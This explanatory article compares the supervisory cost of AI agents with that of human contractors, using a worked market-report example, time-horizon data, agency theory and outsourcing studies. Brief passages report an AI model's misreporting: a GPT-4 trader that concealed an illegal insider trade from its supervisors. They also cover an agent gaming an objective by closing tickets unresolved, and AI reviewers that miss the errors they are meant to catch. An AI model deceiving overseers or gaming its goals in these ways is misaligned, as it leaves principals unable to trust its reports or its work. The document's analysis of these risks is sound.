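# The Cost of Supervising AI Agents Compared with Human Contractors

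## What supervising delegated work consists of

Supervisory cost is the time and money that a person or organisation spends specifying, monitoring, checking and correcting delegated work. It comes on top of the price of the work itself, such as a freelancer's fee, an outsourcing firm's invoice or the charge for running an AI model. In economics, the principal is the party that delegates the work and answers for the result. The delegate, which does the work, may be a human contractor or an AI agent. A human contractor is a freelancer, remote team or outsourcing firm that works under a contract and is not on the principal's staff. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step.

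Supervisory cost is easy to underestimate because most of it is hidden in salaries that the principal pays anyway, while the price of the work appears on a bill. *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) counts as "extra costs" all the time, effort and resources that a client spends beyond its payments to the vendor, from writing requirements to coordinating the two teams, and points out that these can cancel the saving from lower wages. Supervision can make up a much larger share of the total cost with an AI agent. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) calculates expected cost as the sum of execution, verification and correction, but often sets the AI's execution cost to zero for simplicity, because in practice it is so much smaller than a person's. If that is roughly right,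 supervision is nearly the whole cost of using an agent.

### One market report, commissioned twice

Suppose a firm that makes coffee grinders for cafés is considering selling in Poland. Its sales manager wants a ten-page market report and a spreadsheet with competitors, their prices and a five-year sales forecast. The minutes and dollars in this example are invented to illustrate where a principal's time goes, and are not evidence of how much time either delegate takes in practice.

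The manager finds a freelancer and agrees a fixed price of $1,500. The count excludes time spent searching and negotiating, or choosing an AI product, because this comes before supervision starts. Dibbern and colleagues also leave out costs that arise before the contract. The manager spends an hour writing a brief covering what decision the report has to support, which competitors matter, and which columns the spreadsheet needs. In a half-hour call, the manager then explains things nobody at the firm had written down, for instance that its last distributor inflated the sales figures. During the week the freelancer emails two questions, one of them whether household grinders count as part of the market (they don't). Each answer takes five minutes. On Thursday the freelancer sends an outline, and the manager spends 20 minutes commenting on it.

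The manager spends 45 minutes reading the finished report, 30 tracing figures back to their sources and 15 checking the spreadsheet's formulas, and finds that the forecast uses an old exchange rate and that one competitor appears twice. Writing up these errors takes 15 minutes. The freelancer fixes both without charge, the manager spends 15 minutes checking the changed pages, and the report is good enough to accept.

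Now the manager gives the same commission to an AI agent. Typing the brief takes 30 minutes. Because there is no call, the manager has to provide the background in writing, and spends 15 minutes picking out old sales sheets, adding a note about the distributor and giving the agent access to a folder. The agent starts at once but stops twice for permission, once to buy a trade association's data and once to open the customer database. Handling the two requests takes the manager ten minutes. The agent produces a draft within the hour. The manager skims it for ten minutes and sees that the market total includes household grinders, because the brief said only "coffee grinders" and the agent did not ask, though it might have on another run. The manager spends 15 minutes rewriting the brief, and the agent starts over. Checking the second draft takes 80 minutes, and the manager finds that one of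 the cited sources does not contain the number in the text. The manager spends another 20 minutes having the agent find a new source, cutting a paragraph that depended on the old one and fixing a formula by hand, and then accepts the report.

Sorting those minutes by purpose gives the four components of supervisory cost.

| Component | What it covers | Freelancer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification cost | Saying what is wanted, including passing on the background knowledge the delegate needs | 90 min | 60 min |
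| Monitoring cost | Following the work while it is under way, including answering questions and approving steps | 30 min | 10 min |
| Checking cost | Finding out whether a finished piece of work is right | 105 min | 90 min |
| Correction cost | Putting right the errors that checking finds, whoever does the repair | 15 min | 20 min |
| Total | | 240 min | 180 min |

A principal can put the effort of specification into teaching the delegate enough about the business to work out the details alone, or into writing the details down so fully that the delegate doesn't need that understanding. Dibbern and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier theorists, call the second approach knowledge substitution. The manager's call with the freelancer was an example of teaching, and the second brief's line about household grinders was one of substitution. Substitution works badly when the knowledge is hard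 to put into words.

Monitoring and checking can partly replace each other. Twenty minutes on Thursday's outline may save the manager from rejecting a whole report on Friday. But there is always more to check, and deeper checks take more work. In Huang and colleagues' model, early effort catches the obvious errors, while later effort means recomputing results, comparing outside sources or calling in an expert. In the market report, the manager can spot a duplicated competitor by reading the table, but has to open a source to discover that it lacks the number. To notice a missing competitor, the manager would have to redo part of the research.

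Who pays varies most for correction. The freelancer on a fixed price absorbed the repair, and one on an hourly rate would have charged for it. An agent's second attempt costs little to run, but the principal still has to give it instructions. In the most expensive case, the principal discards the work and does the job personally, which Huang and colleagues assume happens whenever a worker detects an AI error. An undetected error adds nothing to supervisory cost, however much the firm later loses by acting on it, so a low supervisory cost can be the result of inadequate checking.

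With agents, specification and correction can be hard to tell apart because a new instruction can serve as either. A workable rule is to count the instruction as specification if the delegate followed a brief that was wrong, and as correction if the delegate departed from a sound one.

### Three yardsticks that can disagree

Studies measure supervision in different units. Some report hours of supervision per accepted piece of work, and others report hours per week. A third group reports the cost of the supervisor's time as a share of the contract price. The choice of unit can determine whether AI agents or human contractors appear to need less supervision.

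Suppose the grinder firm orders such reports for ten weeks, each on a different country, and an hour of the manager's time costs $60. The freelancer delivers one report a week for $1,500. Each takes four hours to supervise, and the manager can use eight of the ten. The agent delivers four reports a week at $20 each. Each takes three hours to supervise, and the manager can use 30 of the 40. The acceptance rate, the share of delivered work that the principal can use without redoing it, is 80% for the freelancer and 75% for the agent.

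| Yardstick | Freelancer | AI agent | Lighter burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision hours per accepted report | 40 ÷ 8 = 5 | 120 ÷ 30 = 4 | AI agent |
| Supervision as a share of contract value | $240 ÷ $1,500 = 16% | $180 ÷ $20 = 900% | Freelancer |
| Hours of supervision a week | 4 | 12 | Freelancer |

Supervision comes to 900% of the agent's price only because that price is so low. Including supervision, a usable report costs the firm $2,175 from the freelancer and about $267 from the agent. Doubling the freelancer's fee would halve the freelancer's share to 8% without saving the manager any time. Shares of contract value are useful for comparing outsourcing contracts of similar price, but they are misleading when one of the delegates costs almost nothing.

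Weekly hours depend on volume. If the firm wanted one report a week from either delegate, the agent would take three hours of supervision and the freelancer four, and the ranking would reverse. The weekly figure still matters to the manager, whose time may limit how many agents the firm can use. Hours per accepted piece is the best of the three measures for comparing delegates, but someone has to record which pieces the principal accepted, and the pieces have to be alike.

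### What agents can do at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Where answers can be checked, the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to the news site The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models are less capable at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time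 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports, however, that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real everyday office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

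METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of a working week describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent runs unattended, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. It likens the person in the comparison to a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no knowledge of the project, which is the right comparison for a principal choosing between a contractor and an agent. But the tasks are self-contained, with full instructions and automatic scoring, so the researchers have already specified the work and a program checks it.

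A 50% success rate also does not show which results a manager can trust. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager who cannot tell in advance which group the market report belongs to has to check it.

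Ordinary work looks even harder for AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task can be for an AI to succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports that the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same success rate were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The exact ratios deserve little weight because METR did not measure these values directly, but its own caveats give reason to expect a large gap between tidy test tasks and the work employees actually delegate.

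These figures date quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Going from 50 minutes to a working week in 20 months takes between five and six doublings, though this is a rough comparison because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's stronger human testers may also have taken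 the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

A result from early 2025 therefore describes supervising agents that could handle only shorter tasks. To stay within a 50-minute horizon, a manager would have had to split a week-long job into several dozen pieces and write a brief and do a check for each. Today the manager might write one brief and do one long check. Supervision times measured in early 2025 are a poor guide to current ones and could be too high or too low, because fewer handovers save time but a larger, more polished product may take longer to verify. The experiments are still useful for estimating things like how long people take to read and test what they receive. Studies of human contractors stay relevant for longer because the length of task a contractor can handle does not double every few months.

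### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show which costs should rise or fall when the delegate changes, provided its assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure how many hours supervision takes. Outsourcing studies measure the cost of managing real contracts, but only with human delegates. Experiments that replace a human teammate with an agent can isolate the effect of the replacement, usually on a short task. Timing people while they direct and check an agent shows how many minutes each part of supervision takes, though often there is no contractor for comparison. Benchmarks that price the same task for agents and humans are good evidence on price and acceptance rate, but they reveal less about supervision because the researchers write the briefs and do the grading. Organisations' records cover real work at full scale, but the organisations choose what to release and may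 never have logged their supervisors' time. Surveys can be used to estimate those unlogged hours, but they depend on people remembering them correctly.

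## What economic theory predicts about supervising people and AI agents

### Why principals supervise the people they hire

Economists explain supervision as a response to what the principal, the person delegating the work, cannot see. The manager of the coffee-grinder firm reads the freelancer's market report but does not watch the research. If the section on competitors is thin, the manager can't tell whether Polish firms publish little or the freelancer stopped looking early. Economists call the unseen effort hidden action, and the temptation to skimp on it moral hazard.

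Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called the resulting losses agency costs and divided them into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restricting the delegate. Bonding is what the delegate spends on reassuring the principal, such as by giving a guarantee. The residual loss is the value lost because the delegate's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. Supervisory cost does not include the residual loss, which tends to grow when the principal supervises less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this trade-off to AI agents: the more an agent may do without approval, the less the principal has to review and the more actions can go wrong. If the manager let the agent buy data without asking, the firm would save a few minutes per report but occasionally pay for the wrong dataset.

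Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when effort can't be observed directly, pay should depend on an observation to the extent that it reveals effort. This is called the informativeness principle. *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) uses a later version with two observations, the result of the work and the reported inputs, such as hours. The weight on each should be inversely proportional to its noise, measured as variance. If results are four times as noisy as hours, pay should respond four times as strongly to hours as to results. If both are very noisy, pay should hardly vary, because variable pay would only expose the delegate to risk, and the delegate would want compensation for it. The theory thus explains hourly billing, bonuses for results and flat retainers as responses to different information problems.

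The same model implies that hourly contracts with people become harder to supervise, even for a principal who never uses an AI agent. Many contractors now use AI themselves, and the client sees the same slides and spreadsheets as before while the hours behind them vary widely. The client can therefore learn less about effort from timesheets. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos point out that about a quarter of the consulting firm McKinsey's global fees now come from outcome-based pricing. That fits their prediction, though a shift at one firm could have other causes.

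When the principal can't observe effort, delegation also costs more even if nobody shirks. A delegate with nothing to lose has no reason to try, so the principal has to give the delegate some surplus, which economists call an agency rent. According to the forum post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, rents tend to be higher for more complex tasks. They also depend on what the delegate knows that the principal doesn't, how accurately the principal can judge the value of the work, and how much competition the delegate faces.

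When a principal can measure only some parts of a job, strong incentives on those parts lead people to neglect the rest. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) restates their lesson. If the grinder firm paid per competitor listed, it would probably get a long list with unreliable prices. The manager would then have to check the prices or stop paying per competitor.

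Oliver Williamson's transaction-cost economics starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every contingency. A delegate may exploit the gaps, for example by billing for work not done. This is opportunism, which means pursuing one's own interest at the principal's expense. The danger grows as the two sides invest in each other. Once a freelancer has spent three reports learning the grinder business, the firm can replace them only by teaching someone else, and the freelancer can use that to raise the price. Studies of outsourced work find, however, that most client costs arise without opportunism. Even honest parties spend time on incomplete contracts, because someone has to settle each gap as it appears. The type of contract affects how easily they can do this. Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis, whose work Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos cite, found that a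 fixed price encourages the vendor to cut costs, while payment for actual costs makes it easier to change a complex project halfway.

An AI agent does not shirk to gain free time, but its principal can face similar problems. An agent may satisfy a written objective in a useless way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent told to resolve customer tickets quickly, which closes them unresolved. This resembles the way people neglect unmeasured work when their pay depends on measured work, although the agent is not paid. An agent also reads material that the principal never sees, such as a seller's web page, and may act on claims the principal would have rejected.

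The principal also cannot simply rely on the agent's account of what it did. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and concealed the reason from its supervisors, although nobody had instructed it to deceive them. One test of an old model provides little evidence of how often current agents do this, but it shows that hidden information can be a problem even when the agent has no financial interest of its own.

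### Which remedies carry over to an AI agent

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that human and AI delegates differ mainly in why they fail. People often fail because of their motivation, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case. Honest people can be incompetent too, so the distinction isn't sharp. But the usual contractual remedies work mainly by changing motivation, and when the delegate is an AI agent, they may affect the agent, its vendor, or neither.

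Payment on acceptance gives a contractor a reason to do the work properly, provided the principal can recognise bad work, but it has no effect on an AI agent, which never receives the money. *Governing AI Agents* cites a warning by the philosopher Matthew Oliver against building agents that care about their own resources, since this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Some theorists instead treat the agent and its vendor as one. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models the agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the task, because vendors seek profit. This reasonably describes how a vendor decides how much computing power to use on a job, but only if the vendor charges by result. Under a subscription, the vendor earns the same whether or not the principal uses the work. A vendor that charges for usage earns more when a failed first attempt has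 to be repeated.

A human contractor's reputation gives them a reason to do good work and helps the principal predict how they will perform. An AI agent has nothing to lose, but its track record can be very informative because thousands of customers use the same model. However, that record describes average performance on other people's tasks, and a new version may behave differently. The vendor has an incentive to maintain quality, since its sales suffer if its product becomes known for bad work, but this incentive is weak when buyers cannot recognise bad work. In that case, Catalini and colleagues expect a "lemons market", in which cheap, unaudited output drives out careful work.

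Liability is harder to transfer to an AI agent than to a human contractor. A principal can sue a contractor over defective work, though a freelancer with few assets may be unable to pay. An AI agent has no assets and cannot be sued. The principal can sue the agent's vendor if the vendor's terms or the law make it responsible, and Catalini and colleagues predict that vendors will compete on their ability to insure results. Until a vendor accepts the risk, much of it stays with the principal. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that a principal who fails to oversee an agent may face a claim for negligent supervision, so liability gives the principal a reason to supervise more.

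The prospect of repeat business makes a contractor more careful, and later jobs take less explaining because the contractor remembers the firm. An AI agent does not work harder to win the next order. It can keep notes or files between jobs, which replace part of that memory, but someone has to check that they are right. The agent's vendor wants renewals, but one small customer's dissatisfaction with ten market reports will hardly matter to it. If the firm keeps its own instructions and background files, it can change vendors more easily than contractors, because it does not lose a person who knows the business.

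The law provides one more substitute for supervision. A person who is legally an agent owes the principal loyalty, so the principal need not list every way the agent must not act against the principal's interests. Not every freelancer owes this duty. AI agents do not show this loyalty by default, according to *Governing AI Agents*, and for-profit companies build the most advanced ones. A principal who wants the same protection has to write more of it into the instructions, so theory predicts a higher specification cost for anything a loyal person would understand without being told.

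Random checks should save a principal more time with contractors than with AI agents, because the risk of being caught deters contractors from shirking. Suppose a freelancer could save $250 worth of time by skipping the source research for a report, but would lose the $1,500 fee if caught. If a check exposes the omission 90% of the time, the freelancer gains nothing by skimping once the manager checks more than about 19% of reports, because 0.19 × 0.9 × $1,500 is just over $250. Randomly checking one report in five is therefore enough to deter shirking on all five. Checking one in five of an AI agent's reports gives the manager a rough estimate of how often the agent errs, but does not improve the other four. Nor do checks on some of a contractor's reports prevent honest mistakes in the rest, so the difference between contractors and agents should be largest where a contractor's failures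 come from lack of effort.

### The choice between doing, delegating and checking

Huang and colleagues formally model the value of a check. In their model, a worker inside an institution decides how far to rely on AI. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result, both between zero and one. A detection function φ(s) gives the probability of finding an error at each level of effort. It is zero without effort, and each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. A common form is φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where a higher α means a better checker.

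Let w be the probability that the worker does the task correctly alone, and a the probability that the AI does. If the worker detects an AI error, the worker redoes the task. There are then three ways to end up with a correct result: the worker does it alone, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker finds and repairs the error. Adding them gives

success = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

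For the cost, let C be the worker's cost of doing the task, K the cost of running the AI and V(s) the cost of checking. Then

cost = (1 − d)C + d[K + V(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)C]

The last term is the expected cost of redoing work after a detected error. The worker chooses d and s to best balance success, failure and cost.

Suppose a task takes the principal ten hours, the delegate is right 80% of the time, and a one-hour check finds 90% of errors without raising false alarms. Assume also that the principal never fails at the task and that the delegate's price is negligible. In 18% of cases (0.2 × 0.9), the check finds an error and the principal spends ten hours redoing the work, which adds 1.8 hours on average. Including the hour of checking, the principal spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, compared with ten for doing it alone. In another 2% of cases (0.2 × 0.1), the check misses an error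 and the principal unknowingly accepts a wrong result.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those unseen errors do. Suppose accepting a wrong report does as much damage as losing 100 hours. Delegating without a check then loses the equivalent of 20 hours on average (0.2 × 100), which is worse than spending ten hours doing the work. Delegating with a check takes 2.8 hours and adds 2 hours of expected harm, for a total of 4.8 hours.

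Whether to delegate also depends on the principal's skill at checking. If the one-hour check finds only 60% of errors, the total for delegating is 10.2 hours, so the principal should do the task alone in ten. If the check finds 62%, the total is 9.84 hours and the principal should delegate. This two-percentage-point improvement cuts the principal's own work from ten hours to about 2.2 hours of checking and repair, but raises the share of wrong results from zero to 7.6%.

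The jump occurs because both equations are linear in d. For a given level of checking, each additional bit of delegation brings the same gain or loss, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in skill that turns a loss into a gain flips the whole decision. Delegating without a check becomes the best option when less is at stake. If a wrong report wastes 30 hours, unchecked delegation wastes an average of six, and a one-hour check is worthwhile only for someone who finds more than a quarter of the errors. In the model's smooth version, checking effort starts near zero at this boundary and rises gradually, but real checks often have a minimum length, which makes this change abrupt too. Huang and colleagues show that the switch between working alone and delegating also becomes gradual if heavier delegation carries a rising penalty of its own.

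The person who checks an AI's work seldom bears the full loss from an error, so delegating can suit the worker but hurt the firm. Suppose a task takes ten hours to do without the AI, and the worker treats a wrong report as a loss of 100 hours, but the firm loses 200. A worker who finds 62% of errors delegates, while one who finds slightly fewer does the task without the AI. Delegating raises the firm's expected loss, including the worker's time, from ten hours to about 17. A better AI can have the same effect. If its accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, even a worker who cannot check at all will delegate, because the worker's expected loss of nine hours is now less than the ten hours of work, and 9% of results will be wrong where none were before.

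Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician got every label right on 44.7% of 38 cases alone and on 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone managed 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. According to the model, checking took up 91% of that shorter time but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, so the clinician would do better to work alone. The estimate is fragile because the clinician with AI got only one more case right than the AI alone. The example shows how to fit the model to data but does not test the model.

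When this model is extended to contractors, the price K is no longer negligible. In the worked example, a contractor has to charge less than the value of 7.2 hours of the principal's time to be cheaper than the principal doing the job, even before counting the harm from unseen errors. The delegate's accuracy is no longer fixed either, because a contractor may take more care when a check is likely. A contractor can also repair the work, whereas the model assumes that the worker repairs it.

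### When a second attempt is worth asking for

If the delegate redoes rejected work correctly and the principal checks it again, the principal's expected time in the example falls by more than half, from 2.8 hours to 1.18. The first check takes one hour, and 18% of cases need a second one-hour check. This saving depends on the second attempt being right. The 2% of errors that the first check misses still go undetected. The table is based on the principal doing the job personally if the second attempt also visibly fails, and it excludes the time needed to explain the error.

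| Chance that the second attempt is right | Principal's expected hours | Errors that pass unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.18 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.99 | 2.9% |
| 0% | 2.80 | 3.8% |

A second attempt that is sure to fail is worse than redoing the work at once, even though both take 2.8 hours. The second check takes an hour, and the principal recovers that hour only because one bad result in ten passes the check and is never redone.

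A contractor's second attempt is likely to succeed when the first failed through carelessness or a misunderstanding. The client can withhold payment to discourage carelessness or explain the task to clear up a misunderstanding, and the contractor will remember either on the next job. Neither helps if the contractor lacks the skill. An AI agent doesn't respond to withheld payment, but it can use an explanation, a missing document or a corrected brief. Its second attempt can also succeed by chance, since the same instructions may produce a different result on another run.

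Retrying a failed task is less useful than the average success rate suggests. In METR's example, the GPT-5 agent always solved about a third of its tasks, never solved another third, and solved the rest inconsistently. If it solves the inconsistent tasks half the time, its overall success rate is 50%. But a task it has just failed is probably one it never solves, and a plain repeat has only a one in six chance of success. The principal needs to find out why the first attempt failed, which takes time that a simple count of checking hours leaves out.

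Unlimited retries let through many errors when the delegate is usually wrong. Suppose a principal keeps sending work back until something passes the 90% check. If the delegate is right 80% of the time on every attempt, this takes 1.22 hours on average, and 2.4% of accepted results are wrong. If the delegate is right only 20% of the time, it takes 3.6 hours, and 29% of accepted results are wrong, because repeated attempts give bad work many chances to pass. Retrying is tempting with agents because another attempt costs almost nothing to run. Contractors limit it by charging for the extra work or refusing to do it.

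Often the principal doesn't need a full second attempt. Huang and colleagues also consider partial repairs, which take only a fraction of the original effort. If the principal can repair a bad report in two hours, the expected time in the example is 1.36 hours, close to the best case for sending it back.

### What it costs to keep a checker alert

In a firm, the person who checks the work is usually an employee, and the firm can't see how carefully they check, so the problem of hidden action applies to the checker too. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what it costs to motivate checkers. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their result as the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a firm has to pay more to ensure consistent oversight as an AI system makes fewer errors.

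*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general version. The AI errs with probability p, and a checker who makes an effort finds the error with probability q. Effort therefore raises the chance of a correct final result by only p × q. If the firm pays a bonus for each correct result, the bonus multiplied by p × q has to cover the cost of the effort. Suppose the checker's effort costs $60 and finds 90% of errors. With an error rate of 20%, the bonus must be at least $333. At 2% it must be $3,333, and at 0.2% it must be $33,333. The firm pays this bonus on nearly every report, because nearly every report is correct.

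Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy and the checker is risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. They also prove that the payment grows without limit as errors disappear under any other scheme based only on accuracy. But their lower bound for those other schemes rises only with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral checker. As the error rate falls from 20% to 0.2%, that logarithm grows about fourfold, while 1/p grows a hundredfold. The steepest version of the paradox may therefore be limited to bonuses that rise linearly with accuracy.

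The result also depends on payments never being negative. A heavy fine for each missed error would motivate the checker at little cost to the firm, which would rarely impose it, but an employer can take only so much from an employee. A principal who does the checking personally, and bears the loss from errors, needs no bonus. In the worked example, where a wrong result causes 100 hours of harm, the one-hour check is worthwhile until the error rate drops to about 1.2%. Below that rate, the principal is right to stop checking. The paradox applies at error rates where the firm still wants the check but the employee would rather skip it.

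The algebra applies to people as well as AI, since checking a contractor who errs on 2% of reports is as dull as checking an AI with the same error rate. But some contractors are more careful when they know they may be checked, so a firm gets more for its money when it pays checkers to stay vigilant over people than over AI. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that checkers relax as AI improves. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of AI. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one stayed more alert. The study is evidence for how the theory says checkers behave, but not for the size of the bonus it predicts.

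Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work to be checked. Suppose the firm plants one in 5% of reports and pays the checker only for finding those. A bonus of $1,333 per planted error is enough, because the expected bonus is then 0.05 × 0.9 × $1,333, or about $60 per report, however rarely the AI errs. The scheme suits data labelling, the setting they study, where tasks are short, numerous and similar. It is harder to use for ten-page market reports, because someone has to invent mistakes that look natural, record them and remove them afterwards, which adds to the supervisory work.

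Wharton suggests other responses, including AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. In the example, a checker who knows that most errors are in the forecast can check only the forecast, where the error rate is high.

### Whether checking can get cheaper as fast as execution

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and available knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out how good the result was, divided by the checker's experience. Doubling the world's computing power would therefore halve the cost of automating the task but not change the cost of checking it.

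The delay differs greatly even within one report. The grinder firm's manager can test a spreadsheet formula in a minute and compare a competitor's price with its website in five, but nobody can fully check the five-year sales forecast until five years have passed. Catalini and colleagues include the risk of being responsible for the result during that time in the cost of checking, so their measure covers more than the supervisor's hours. Experience helps a checker judge a result sooner, but expert checkers earn more. If pay rises faster than experience, hiring a better checker makes each check more expensive. Automation may also reduce the supply of future experts by removing the junior work people learn from.

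The paper's central quantity is the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage minus the share whose results people can afford to check. A growing gap means more work that is cheap to produce but too expensive to check. The gap can be misleading because it compares two totals and ignores which tasks are in each. If AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, the gap is zero. But as few as 20% of tasks could be in both groups, leaving 40% that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check.

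In the worked example, a manager with 20 hours a week for supervision can handle about 17 tasks at 1.18 hours each. A faster or cheaper agent doesn't raise that number, and a more accurate one raises it only slightly, because the first check alone takes an hour. The limit matters less with contractors because their fees usually restrict how much work a firm orders. The first half of the claim, that execution is getting much cheaper, has support from sources such as the cost estimates in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. The second half, that human checking time stays fixed, is mostly an assumption. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes this time as fixed by biology, but the model itself allows better tools to shorten the delay and raise the number of results a person can check.

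Software can already check some work, such as by running tests on computer code or confirming a mathematical proof, and Catalini and colleagues accept that such cases are safe to automate. But they count any check that becomes measurable as execution, and use the word "verification" only for the checks that remain. Part of their argument, that human checking cannot be automated, is therefore true by definition, because a check no longer counts as human checking once it is automated. The theory doesn't give a figure for how much checking remains, which is what matters to a principal.

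Where no test exists, one AI system can review another's work, but Catalini and colleagues object that the two may share blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its results wrong, an AI reviewer normally finds 90% of errors, and the agent corrects every error the reviewer finds. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 2% of results remain wrong. But if half of the agent's errors are of a kind the reviewer never notices, it finds only 45% of them, and 11% of results remain wrong. A manager who trusts the 90% figure will underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of more than five. Checking a sample by hand would reveal this, so some human review is needed to find out how much of it the AI reviewer can replace.

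Software needs no bonus to check carefully, but it solves the vigilance problem only if the firm can do without a human checker. If software reduces the error rate from 20% to 2%, the bonus needed to keep a person looking for the remaining errors rises tenfold, and in the example the firm still wants that person at 2%. If the software brings the error rate below about 1.2%, the firm can drop the human check and accept the occasional failure. Better automated checks could therefore make human supervision more expensive before making it unnecessary. Where errors are very costly, firms may need a human checker for a long time.

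The same software can check a contractor's work. It may even do this better than it checks an agent's, because a person is less likely to make the mistakes an AI reviewer misses, unless the contractor used a similar model to write the report. Automated checking should still save more with agents, because an agent can retry its work against an automated test repeatedly, overnight and for little money, without anyone explaining the failures to it, whereas each rejection sent to a contractor takes days to resolve and perhaps leads to an argument about who pays.

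## What clients have spent on managing outsourced work

Companies have paid outside firms to write and run their software for decades, and estimates of the cost of managing these firms range from about 4% to about 50% of the contract price. The low figures are for ordinary IT outsourcing, and the high one is for American companies that sent work abroad in the early 2000s, much of it to India. The contractors were all human, but the studies show why some were much more expensive to manage than others, and several of the reasons could also apply to AI agents.

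### Management as a share of the contract price

Barthélemy surveyed 50 companies for *The Hidden Costs of IT Outsourcing* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2001). Finding a vendor and drafting the contract cost them $500,000 on average, or about 3% of the total cost of outsourcing. Monitoring the vendor, bargaining with it and negotiating changes then cost about $300,000 a year, or 8% of the yearly contract. The 8% leaves out the transition, a period of about a year in which the client's own staff help the vendor learn the job, so it misses much of the cost of specifying the work. Most managers knew how long the transition took but not what it cost.

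The percentages are higher for smaller contracts. For a $1.5 million contract, the averages were 6% for search and contracting and 14% for management. Spending also varied widely between clients. An American oil company spent almost 17% of a $12 million yearly contract on management, where about 6% was normal, because it was handling four vendors at once and had not planned for the work. Its outsourcing fees were 7% to 8% (about $1 million a year) lower than its old internal costs, but management cost it $2 million.

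Barthélemy argues that spending on vendor selection and contract writing reduces later management costs. A tyre manufacturer with a $10 million contract spent only three months and $50,000 on these two steps, and two years later its management costs had reached 35% of the yearly contract amount. The argument is plausible, but a few cases can't establish it, because a company that prepares carefully may also be better at managing vendors.

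According to Tech Monitor, Leslie Willcocks of the London School of Economics gave a similar estimate for ordinary outsourcing, putting the internal cost of managing the relationship at 4% to 8% of the contract.

Rottman and Lacity interviewed 159 clients, suppliers and advisers for *Proven Practices for Effectively Offshoring IT Work* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2006). The client companies' transaction costs were nearly 50% of contract value for offshore projects, compared with 5% to 10% for domestic ones. These costs can include choosing a vendor and negotiating with it, so supervision alone may have cost less.

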